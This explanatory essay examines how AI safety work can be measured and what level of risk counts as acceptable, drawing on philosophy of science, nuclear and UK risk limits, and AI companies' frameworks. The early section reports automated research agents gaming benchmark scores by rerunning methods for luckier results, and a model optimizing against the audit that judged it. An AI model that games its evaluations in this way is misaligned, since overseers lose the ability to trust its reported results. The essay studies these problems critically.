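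The agents' methods also made the models less useful. Anthropic says in its summary that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities", but according to the paper, the trained models' scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures. On five of them, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. These methods still passed the check because the test was too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. A company might accept such a loss in return for a large reduction in deception, but the price of $4 an hour doesn't account for it.

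#### From benchmark scores to deployed models

A model can score higher on a benchmark without behaving better in general. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had not seen, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). Methods carried over much better when the team used several different benchmarks. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by repeating the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result.

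The closest test to real use involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried more than 50 ways to train it over about 60 hours. The best method reached 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. This figure compares training methods and doesn't measure how much risk they removed. The normal procedure has to deal with many problems besides these ten, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise its score on the same kind of audit that judged the result.

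Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, or prevent harm once customers used the model. Agents also can't work on a failure that nobody has written a test for. After its models attacked real organisations, Anthropic expanded its pre-release tests to include a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Agents could now try to improve a model's score on that exercise, but they couldn't have done so before the attacks.

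*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that automating alignment research could make developers overconfident. It focuses on tasks for which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of test results implies about a much more capable model. If people train agents to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that reviewers are worst at noticing. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes. If ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion when their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 10% when they share a blind spot.

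This argument concerns more advanced automation, and Chen and colleagues chose problems with fixed tests partly to avoid it. They provide good evidence that agents can cheaply find promising methods for those problems. But to compare the agents with measures A and B, a manager would need to know how much closing 85% of the deception gap in a small model lowers the yearly risk of severe harm, which the experiment was not designed to estimate.

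## Whether effectiveness can be measured without a value judgement

Suppose researchers could make the estimate that the manager lacks, and work out exactly how much each filter or training method lowers the yearly risk of severe harm. They would then know how efficient each one is. According to a simple argument, they still wouldn't know whether a developer's safety work is effective:

1. To call safety work effective is to say that it meets a standard.
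2. The standard is that the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards are in place, is acceptable.
3. No measurement determines how much risk is acceptable.
4. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

Therefore, technical means alone cannot establish that safety work is effective.

The first three premises are enough for this conclusion. The fourth matters because it applies even when everyone has agreed on how much risk is acceptable.

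### Measuring risk reduction without a threshold

People who write safety cases accept the first two premises almost by definition, because they set out to show that a system is "acceptably safe", as Lee, Zhu and colleagues put it in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). Missy Cummings of George Mason University similarly said, at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), that people define and measure risk, whereas safety is a social construct made up of agreed levels of acceptable risk.

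Medicine often uses "effective" differently. A trial can show that a drug works by comparing patients who took it with patients who took a placebo, without anyone first deciding how much illness is acceptable. Safeguards can be judged the same way. Measure B in the earlier example cut a yearly risk from 2% to 0.6%, which is a large reduction whether or not 0.6% is acceptable. If "effective" just means "reduces risk", the argument fails at its first step.

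This is a reasonable use of the word, and it is enough for some decisions. A developer choosing between two filters that cost the same and block equally few harmless questions only needs to know which one stops more attacks. But people deciding whether to release a model need to know whether the filter is effective enough, and a filter can stop more attacks than another while still letting too many through.

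Requiring zero risk is a value judgement too. Cummings also defined safety as freedom from risk, but no useful model would meet that standard, so insisting on it means giving up everything a model could do for people to remove the last fraction of risk.

Evaluators often compare a new system with whatever people already use. Lee and colleagues note that many AI systems have no fixed set of right answers to test against, so evaluators infer that a system is safe if it is no worse than a baseline. The baseline is often a human or automated system that nobody formally certified. Suppose government officials wrongly reject 5% of bids for public contracts, and an AI system wrongly rejects 4%. The AI system is an improvement, but the comparison doesn't establish whether bidders should have to accept either rate.

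### Finding acceptable risk in behaviour and prices

Some researchers have rejected the third premise because they think acceptable risk is a fact about society that one can measure like any other. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) describes two ways to measure it, by surveying people or by analysing statistics about what they already do.

In a 1969 article in *Science*, the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to infer what risks people accept. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies. For example, he counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that figure as a benchmark for nuclear power. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary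 ones. He also concluded that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk.

Applying this to AI would require someone to decide which risks are voluntary. A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice takes a risk voluntarily, but a person who dies in an epidemic that a stranger started with a chatbot's help does not. Employees whose company makes them use a model are in between. Accident statistics don't supply this classification, which could change the limit by a factor of 1,000 on Starr's figures.

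In a study published in 1978, psychologists tested Starr's assumption by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought the existing risks were too high, whereas Starr's assumption implied that they would find most of them acceptable. The risks they perceived also had little systematic relationship to the benefits. Greater risks went with greater benefits only after the participants had adjusted each risk to a level they would accept. How much risk they would accept for a given benefit also depended on qualities such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and how much they dread it.

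The participants did trade risk against benefit, as Starr supposed, but they didn't think society had got the balance right. They were 76 members of one organisation, so they can't speak for the public. A better survey would show more accurately what people would accept, but someone would still have to decide whether to adopt their answers as the standard, and whether to give more weight to the people most exposed to a risk. At the same workshop, Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society said that power can determine how much risk is acceptable and who bears it. A high accident rate may therefore show only that the victims were in no position to refuse the risk, which is another problem with using past behaviour as the standard.

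The psychologists developed their criticism in a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), and in a book, *Acceptable Risk*, the following year. They argued that people choose between options, each with costs, benefits and some risk, rather than accepting risks in isolation. A 0.6% yearly risk might be acceptable when the only way to lower it costs a billion dollars, but the same risk might be unacceptable once somebody finds a way to halve it for a thousand. If they are right, there is no single acceptable level for researchers to discover.

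Cost-benefit analysis is less open to this objection because it compares options. Analysts put a price on risk, usually by observing how much extra pay people want for slightly more dangerous jobs. US agencies use $10 million per death. At that price, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost $1 trillion, and a safeguard that lowered its yearly probability by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $1 billion a year. The safeguard is worth buying if it costs less than that, so no committee has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

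However, poorer workers will usually accept a risk for less money. If an analyst used $1 million per death, a figure that might come from a poorer country, the same safeguard would be worth only $100 million. If the safeguard costs $500 million, the choice of figure determines whether it is worth the money. Economists can measure what people in each country are willing to pay, but whether a company should value its potential victims according to their incomes is a value judgement. Fischhoff and colleagues also object that standard cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who gains and who loses. A model could pass the test because its customers gain slightly more than strangers lose.

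All these methods help someone who has to set a limit by showing what people have put up with, what they say they would accept, or what they pay to avoid danger. But to use any of the methods, someone must also decide that one of these facts should determine the standard, so the third premise holds.

### Rudner and Jeffrey on how much evidence is enough

Suppose a legislature settles the matter by limiting the yearly risk to 0.7%. An evaluator then has to decide, from imperfect evidence, whether a developer has met that limit. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this step also needs a value judgement.

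The philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements because they cannot avoid accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner thought most other arguments for the role of values in science were weak, because scientists choose which problems to study before the research begins and can try to keep their biases out of their work.

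A little algebra makes the point clearer. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss from releasing it if it is, and D the loss from holding it back if it isn't. Releasing the model has the lower expected loss when:

p × L < (1 − p) × D

which is the same as:

p < D / (D + L)

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. If holding back a harmless model costs $100 million and releasing a dangerous one costs $900 million, the company should release the model when p is below 10%. If releasing a dangerous one would cost $99.9 billion, p has to be below 0.1%. A test result that puts p at 2% is good enough in the first case but 20 times too high in the second. Fear of a catastrophe is a reason to ask for more evidence before treating the model as safe, but it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous, because the size of the possible loss doesn't affect p.

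Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The evidence that it is clean might be strong enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey but not for a doctor to inoculate a child. Declaring the batch clean for all purposes would be wrong for one of them, but if the scientist reports only the probability that it is clean, each can decide by weighing the consequences of a mistake in their own case.

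This point is persuasive for general-purpose AI, because the same model may write birthday invitations for one customer and control hospital software for another, and a single verdict of "safe" can't suit both. On Jeffrey's view, an evaluator would publish the probabilities of various failures and leave customers and regulators to judge them.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and so has made the same kind of value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either. But he admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives rise to probabilities, it would be hard to put into practice, and it doesn't look much like real science. Physics textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws without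 giving their probabilities.

For AI, the most serious difficulty with Jeffrey's advice is putting it into practice. The advice works well for a measure such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed in a test, because the evaluator can report a count and let others interpret it. It works much less well for the yearly risk of a catastrophe, which an honest analyst might put somewhere between 0.2% and 5%. Publishing that range is better than publishing its midpoint, but the analyst still has to decide how unlikely a figure must be before leaving it out. A regulator with a limit of 0.7% also can't tell from the range whether the developer has met that limit.

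In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by considering the form in which they must report their results. A minister may need to hear that a risk is "low" or "high". An adviser who reduces a vague and complicated set of beliefs to one of these words may cause too much alarm or too little, and it is hard to choose the word sensibly without asking which of these errors would do more damage.

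### Douglas on values inside the research

Jeffrey assumed that scientists could at least arrive at a probability without making value judgements. The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that often they can't. She examined research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Regulators used this research to set limits on human exposure.

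The researchers first had to choose a level of statistical significance, which determines how many more tumours the exposed rats must have for the difference to count as an effect of dioxin. A strict level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms lead to unnecessary regulation that costs industry money, and missed effects leave regulation too weak to protect public health. A larger study would reduce both errors, but even a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. With 50 rats at each dose, the study could not detect the effect of a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, because that dose would cause only half an extra case on average.

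Pathologists have counted different numbers of tumours in the same slides of female rats' livers. The slides came from an influential 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, and pathologists have recounted the tumours at least twice, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990. In 1990, seven experts could not agree on the classifications and settled them by majority vote. The state of Maine relaxed its regulation after that count.

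Dioxin will look safer if a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless than if the pathologist calls every one cancerous. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would often help, because their leanings would then affect all the groups alike. But the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed obvious signs of poisoning, and most of the borderline growths were in those rats.

Finally, the researchers had to interpret the counts. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours. That could mean that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose, or that the study was too small to detect the harm. Toxicologists had reasonable general grounds for both views, and regulators would set very different limits depending on which they adopted.

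Douglas replies to Jeffrey that policy makers never see most of these choices. They receive a final estimate and can apply their own values to it, but they can't undo the leanings that went into it. She adds that people treat what scientists say as authoritative, and thinks scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes. She gives values a legitimate role only in deciding which mistakes to risk when the evidence leaves room for doubt, and doesn't claim that they can count as evidence. A pathologist who sees a tumour because it would suit the chemical industry, or its critics, is doing bad science.

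A pathologist who leans neither way and just tries to be right as often as possible is treating the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which few people believe about cancer. The pathologist would do better to report the borderline cases separately, which extends Jeffrey's advice to the data. This works if there are only a few such choices, but a large study involves hundreds, and nobody could publish the results of every combination. *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, Douglas's study of the dioxin research, concludes that regulators cannot claim that risk assessment is value free and should change the process accordingly.

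### Which harms count and how errors weigh

AI evaluators make similar choices, starting with what counts as harm. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) discuss what philosophers call thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate something, such as intelligence, health and well-being. They argue that anyone who defines or measures such a concept builds values into the measure, even when aiming only for a neutral common vocabulary. For instance, one framework for comparing progress towards human-level AI left out physical tasks without explaining why, which gave more importance to mental work.

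"Safe" is a thick concept too. Artificial Analysis left manipulation out of its Safety Index, so a model could become much better at deceiving voters without its score falling. The study in which experts forecast epidemics counted only those with more than 100,000 deaths. That threshold is sensible for studying catastrophes, but a safeguard that prevented an epidemic with 90,000 deaths would not count. Once someone has chosen what to include, counting it may be purely technical.

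Evaluators also have to decide how to weigh errors. Artificial Analysis does this openly by giving refusals of harmful requests extra weight in its score. Other weightings are harder to see because they occur in the grading. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get instructions for a chemical weapon. The model clearly refuses 940 times, clearly helps 20 times, and gives a partial answer 40 times, such as a real recipe with a step missing. If the graders count partial answers as refusals, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time. If they count them as help, the figure is 6%. A company that had promised to stay below 5% would have kept its promise only if partial answers count as refusals.

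### What it means to say "cannot rule out"

Evaluators also need to know what to do when the tests are inconclusive. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its framework (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). Because of this possibility, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened security controls, before it had established that the model was that dangerous.

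OpenAI could have reversed the burden of proof. A competitor with the same test results could truthfully have said that nothing showed its model to be at the "Critical" level, and carried on as before. Both statements would fit the evidence, but the two companies would act differently while they remained uncertain.

Suppose evaluators thought there was a 30% chance that the model was at the "Critical" level. By the algebra from Rudner's argument, restricting it would be the better choice if failing to restrict a critical model was more than about 2.3 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. Most people would probably think that it was far worse. But the evaluators couldn't get that ratio from a test of hacking ability, and the two mistakes hurt different people. Much of the harm from unnecessary restrictions falls on OpenAI and on the security teams that have to wait for a useful tool.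 If a dangerous model escapes or a criminal gets hold of it, most of the victims will be people who had no say in the decision.

A company also has to choose a probability below which it will treat a risk as "ruled out", because no amount of testing can show that the probability is zero. By the rule of three, if 300 independent attempts at an attack all fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 1%, and if 3,000 fail, about 0.1%. If "cannot rule out" meant any possibility at all, a company would have to say it about every capable model, and the phrase would be useless for deciding which ones to restrict.

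On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The classification makes the August decision look wise but did not justify it, because taking precautions at 30% can be right even if the model later turns out to be harmless, just as it can be right to evacuate a building for an alarm that turns out to be false. OpenAI's statement showed that the company was willing to make some sacrifices when the evidence was unclear. It did not show whether the precautions were sufficient, which requires a separate judgement about how much risk they left.

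### Setting the target once and measuring the rest

Engineers face all these difficulties and still measure things. A building code specifies how much weight a bridge must carry and with what margin. The people who wrote the code had to consider how much the public would pay for safer bridges, but the inspector doesn't. Whether a beam is too thin under the code doesn't depend on what the inspector thinks about the value of life. A defender of this approach can accept everything Rudner and Douglas say about significance levels and borderline cases, and reply that these choices are just instructions nobody has written down yet. Once society has fixed the limit, the strength of evidence required and the treatment of doubtful cases, only measurement remains.

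This position is compatible with the four-premise argument. Someone still has to make a value judgement, but they can make it once, before the technical work, and preferably in a legislature rather than a laboratory. That would be an advantage, because voters can hold legislators to account more easily than they can a grader reading transcripts. Philosophers still disagree about whether the value judgement can be separated from the technical work in this way. Brian MacGillivray defended value-free risk assessment in 2019. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that his criticisms succeed against some versions of Rudner's argument, but reply that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

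For the engineer's approach to work with AI, several conditions have to hold:

- The limit has to refer to a defined harm over a defined period, such as a 0.7% yearly probability of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people.
- Evaluators have to know how test results relate to that harm.
- Someone has to specify how confident the evaluators must be and what happens when the tests are inconclusive.
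- The rules for grading have to be clear enough that different evaluators reach the same answer.
- The system that people use has to be the system that the evaluators tested, under similar conditions.

A developer could meet the third condition before its next release by writing the rule into its framework. The first condition is politically difficult but technically possible. The second is much harder, because nobody has established how a jailbreak rate of 2% relates to the number of people who die. Engineers, by contrast, know from long experience and well-tested physics how the thickness of a beam relates to the chance of a collapse.

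The last condition often fails too. Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases depend on precise specifications and predictable parts, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds a product on another developer's model may also find that the developer has changed the model without notice. A standard written before these abilities or changes were known may not be enough to assess the system.

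People can therefore fix many of the necessary judgements in advance, but not all of them:

| Judgement | What people can fix in advance | What evaluators may still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | A list of harms and how large each must be | Whether a new kind of harm belongs on the list |
| How to weigh errors | The relative weight of missed attacks and wrongful refusals | How to grade an answer that the rules don't cover |
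| Who bears the burden of proof | The confidence required, and the default if tests fall short of it | Whether a test is still informative if the model may have recognised it |
| How much testing is enough | A minimum number of hours and attempts | Whether to investigate something odd once the minimum is over |

The dioxin research gives reason to doubt that better rules would remove the judgements in the right-hand column. In the 1980s, scientists introduced a new system for classifying abnormalities in rat livers that they hoped would make the readings clearer. The seven experts who resorted to voting in 1990 were using that system.

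These remaining judgements matter most when a result is close to the limit. If evaluators estimated a yearly risk of 0.001% and the limit was 0.7%, a dispute about partial answers would be unlikely to change the verdict. Engineers rely on this when they build in a safety margin. If estimates of the remaining risk from AI can also be wrong by a factor of ten, a developer that wants a comparable margin under a 0.7% limit would have to reduce its estimated risk to about 0.07%. Measure B, at 0.6%, would be far above that. The engineers' approach can work for AI, but at present mainly for developers whose risk is far below or far above the limit.

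For results in between, evaluators can at least disclose their judgements. Rudner thought objectivity lay partly in being precise about which value judgements a scientist had made and which others were possible. Testers with 40 partial answers could publish both 2% and 6%, along with examples of the disputed answers. A regulator who cared most about preventing attacks could then use the higher figure, and readers would know how the graders had treated the disputed answers.

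## How acceptable risk is set, and by whom

A regulator who has both the 2% and the 6% still needs a limit to compare them with. Several dangerous industries have had such limits for decades, and their history shows how people set them.

### Industries that state a number

American regulators licensed nuclear reactors for years without saying how much risk they were accepting. A 1954 law required "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define the term. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that nobody had a method for calculating the risk from commercial reactors until 1975. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better. The agency's advisers drafted trial limits in 1980. The NRC then held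 two workshops with industry, public interest groups and academics, asked for public comments, and spent two years evaluating a revised version before adopting a final policy in 1986.

Under that policy, accidents at a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death, and the reactor should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. If other accidents kill five people in 10,000 each year, accidents at a reactor may add a yearly risk of death of one in two million. Many commenters from industry had wanted a limit of 1%.

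The NRC also wanted nuclear power to be at least about as safe as competing ways of generating electricity. Its advisers had cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people per 10 billion kilowatt-hours. They proposed a ceiling of 10 cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity.

The NRC meant the goals to guide its judgement, not to replace its ordinary rules. The 1983 version left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the NRC saw no basis for measuring those risks. Frontier AI safety frameworks are largely about people who would deliberately use a model to do harm, and a nuclear-style limit on that harm would need the kind of estimate that the NRC did not think it could make for reactors.

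Britain uses two limits instead of one. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote for its inspectors, describes three regions of risk. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. A company may run a risk in the middle region only if it has reduced that risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE consulted the public before it extended this approach beyond nuclear power, and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports more than 150 responses, most of them favourable.

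*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company usually meets the ALARP duty when the cost of reducing a risk further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In the earlier example, a company could pay another $90 million for measure B to remove another 0.9 percentage points of risk. If severe harm would cost $5 billion, that reduction is worth $45 million, so a cost-benefit analyst would reject the measure. A British regulator might still demand it, because a cost of twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. Critics call the principle vague for this reason.

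Koessler and colleagues also collected numerical limits from other industries:

| Activity | Event | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below | Set by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year | Office for Nuclear Regulation |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | Accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year | Health and Safety Commission |
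| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year | Federal Office for the Environment |
| US aircraft | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | – | Federal Aviation Administration |

For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones. It would be hard to argue that the activities they cover differ by that much. Most regulators seem to have copied their figures from other industries or countries, and few worked them out by comparing costs and benefits. The maritime industry tried to do so by estimating how much benefit aviation produces for each death, using airlines' revenues as the measure of benefit, and applying the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because a company's revenue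 may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

The table also mixes limits on each person's risk with limits on the chance of an accident that kills many people, and an AI model could meet one kind and fail the other. Suppose a model creates a 0.7% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Spread across the world's eight billion people, that is a risk of about one in 11 million a year for each person, well inside Britain's "broadly acceptable" region. But 0.7% is 70 times the yearly chance that British regulators call unacceptable for a transport accident, and the epidemic would kill 100 times as many people. A developer that reported only the risk to each person could therefore make the risk of a catastrophe look negligible.

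### Authorities or industry

Government agencies set all the limits in the table. Norway's petroleum regulations instead require each operator to set its own criteria for major accidents, because the operator is fully responsible for finding and controlling hazards. *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) examines this practice using expected utility theory, which weighs each outcome by its probability, and concludes that criteria written by industry would not generally serve society as a whole.

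The risk that is acceptable to a company can differ from the risk that is acceptable to society, as an invented example shows. A company would earn $100 million from a project, but an accident would cost it $1 billion, which is everything it has. The project is worthwhile for the company if the chance of an accident is below 10%. Society as a whole would gain $300 million from the project but lose $20 billion in an accident, so the project is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below 1.5%. If the company sets the criterion, it has a reason to choose a figure closer to 10%.

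A company can also set the limit too low. If it would earn only $10 million and most of the benefit went to other people, it would stop at 1% and turn down some projects that society should want. Abrahamsen and Aven argue that authorities should write the criteria if there are to be any, which leaves open whether a fixed limit is the best way to manage risk.

The best case for leaving more to industry came from Chauncey Starr, the engineer who had tried to infer acceptable risk from accident statistics. By 1981 he was at the Electric Power Research Institute, and he argued that a nuclear company's financial interest in protecting its plant may often lead it to adopt more safety than the public would demand. A company whose reactor melts down loses a very expensive asset. But Starr accepted that the NRC had to set the rules for containment buildings and remote sites, because these protect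 the public without protecting the plant. He also wanted the agency to check that companies acted in their own interest.

Starr's distinction applies well to AI. Keeping thieves away from a model's weights protects the developer's most valuable asset as well as the public. A filter on biological-weapons requests mainly protects the public, and the developer still has its model if somebody gets past the filter and plans an attack. The company might face lawsuits and lose customers, but only if people can trace the attack to its model. By his reasoning, regulators should take the most care to set standards themselves, rather than leave them to developers, for safeguards of this second kind.

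Companies also know things that regulators need, and the NRC could take the nuclear industry's proposals seriously and still choose its own limits. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented the industry, proposed that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. The NRC's draft the following year used the same figure for a large-scale core melt. For the risk to individuals, the forum proposed a limit of one death per 100,000 people a year, apparently looser than the one the NRC adopted. Starr proposed an even looser ceiling of one in 10,000, but with a design target of one in 100 million.

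### Capability thresholds in place of risk limits

At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". The commitments let them define those thresholds by what a model can do instead of how likely it is to cause harm, and most of the industry has done so. SaferAI gave every company it rated a score below 25% for defining risk tolerance.

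A capability threshold is practical because evaluators can test a model's abilities far more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that it mainly captures whether harm is possible. The likelihood of harm also depends on who wants to cause it and how well society can defend itself. For example, a model that can explain how to attack a water system is much more dangerous in a country whose water companies have never updated their software. The threshold can also be too strict. Koessler and colleagues note that a company may restrict a model for an ability that hardly anyone is in a position to misuse.

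The thresholds also don't add up to a limit on a model's total risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers judge each kind of risk separately and rarely explain how to combine them. If a company accepted a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe from each of five independent causes, each would fall under a 0.7% limit, but the total would be about 2.5%. American rocket regulators used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gases and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which kept the total allowed risk about the same but made it explicit.

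### Marginal risk and rising baselines

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. The idea is sensible in itself, because if attackers can already get the same help from another model, withholding a new one protects nobody and deprives its users of something useful. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this measure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They add that companies should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

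The difficulty is choosing a baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers compare a model with human performance, the world at some earlier date, their own previous model, or competitors' models. Some of these baselines change over time, so the total risk can rise without anyone noticing, which researchers call a "boiling frog" effect.

Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 0.1%, and two companies take turns releasing models. Each allows itself to raise the risk by up to 0.1 percentage points above the level after the other's latest release, and each uses the full allowance. The first release raises the risk to 0.2% and the second to 0.3%. After ten releases it is 1.1%, 11 times the starting level, and neither company has broken its rule. If both had measured from the original 0.1%, the second release would have exceeded the limit.

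European transport regulators also compare new systems with the current state of the art, but they require each new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. Since no step may add risk, the baseline level of risk does not gradually rise, as it does when each company may add a little.

Risk can also jump in a single step if companies count competitors' unreleased models when estimating how much risk their own would add. Suppose two companies have each built a model that would raise the yearly risk from 0.1% to 1%. Each expects the other to release, so each calculates that its own model will add almost nothing. Both then release, and the risk rises to 1%, though neither company attributes the increase to its own model. Koessler and colleagues warn of this situation, in which every company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

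Fixing the baseline at a particular date would solve the first problem, though the comparison would become less useful as the world changed. A fixed baseline would not help a careful company whose competitors ignore the rule. That company could stay within its limit, lose its customers to the others, and leave the public in as much danger as before. Only someone with authority over all the companies can limit the total risk.

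### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise between a limit on risk, which is what people care about, and a capability threshold, which evaluators can test. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then analyze how a given AI capability could lead to harm, and use that analysis to set the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the limit.

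Suppose a model may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people, and analysts expect ten groups a year to seriously attempt one. A model that explains textbook biology would raise each group's chance of success by 0.005 points, or about 0.05 points in total, which is within the limit. A model that can also diagnose failed laboratory experiments would raise each group's chance by 0.05 points, or about 0.5 in total. The capability threshold should therefore be set at the ability to diagnose failed experiments, and safeguards would have to prevent at least four fifths of the added risk.

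This would supply a reason why a particular safeguard is good enough for a particular ability, which SaferAI found missing from companies' frameworks. It would also let a company compare different dangers. A company that set its thresholds for biology and hacking separately might be accepting ten times as much risk from one as from the other without knowing it.

But the figures in such a calculation are guesses, and if the 0.05 points should have been 0.005, the threshold is in the wrong place. Koessler and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of risk thresholds. They therefore recommend that, for now, risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. For example, a company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

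They also worry that a company will aim for a low estimate if a high one would stop a release. One remedy is to divide the estimate among several assessors. One would judge how much a model helps someone choose a biological weapon, and others how much it helps with acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing it. No single assessor could then easily produce the total the company wants, although the company would still choose the assessors.

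Another weakness of the proposal is that its limit only informs the decision. One argument for stating a limit in advance is that it stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, and part of that benefit is lost if the company can override the limit. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that fails the calculation if the capability is very useful or the estimate seems unreliable. A company in a hurry will often be able to find one of those reasons. Publishing the limit would at least let outsiders see when the company had overridden it.

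### What companies' decisions reveal

Developers rarely state how much risk they will accept, so people try to infer it from what developers do. The clearest example is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to replace its promise to pause with a policy that depends partly on what its competitors do.

A serious argument for such a condition is that, if a less careful company is about to build an equally capable model, a pause may leave the public no safer and remove one of the more careful companies from the frontier. An unconditional promise that a company would break under pressure is also worth little. But the condition ties the rule for stopping to the moving baseline, so the risk that Anthropic will tolerate can now rise because another company has tolerated more. Other companies can then point to Anthropic to justify tolerating more themselves. This is one way the change could weaken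 frameworks across the industry, as a reviewer for the AI Safety Index feared.

OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days after classifying the model as "Critical", so it must have judged that its safeguards met the standard in its framework. But outsiders can't calculate from that decision how much risk the company was accepting.

A company's decision to release a model generally reveals, at most, an upper bound on its estimate of the chance of disaster. Suppose a release is worth $2 billion to a company, and the company thinks a disaster would cost it $100 billion. If it releases the model, it presumably believes the chance of disaster is below 2%, but it would have made the same decision at 1.9% as at one in a million. Outsiders usually don't know either dollar figure, so they can't calculate even the bound. A delay is just as ambiguous. When Anthropic postponed training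 its next model by two months, it may have had a low tolerance for risk, a high estimate of the risk, or little to lose by waiting.

### Safety cases

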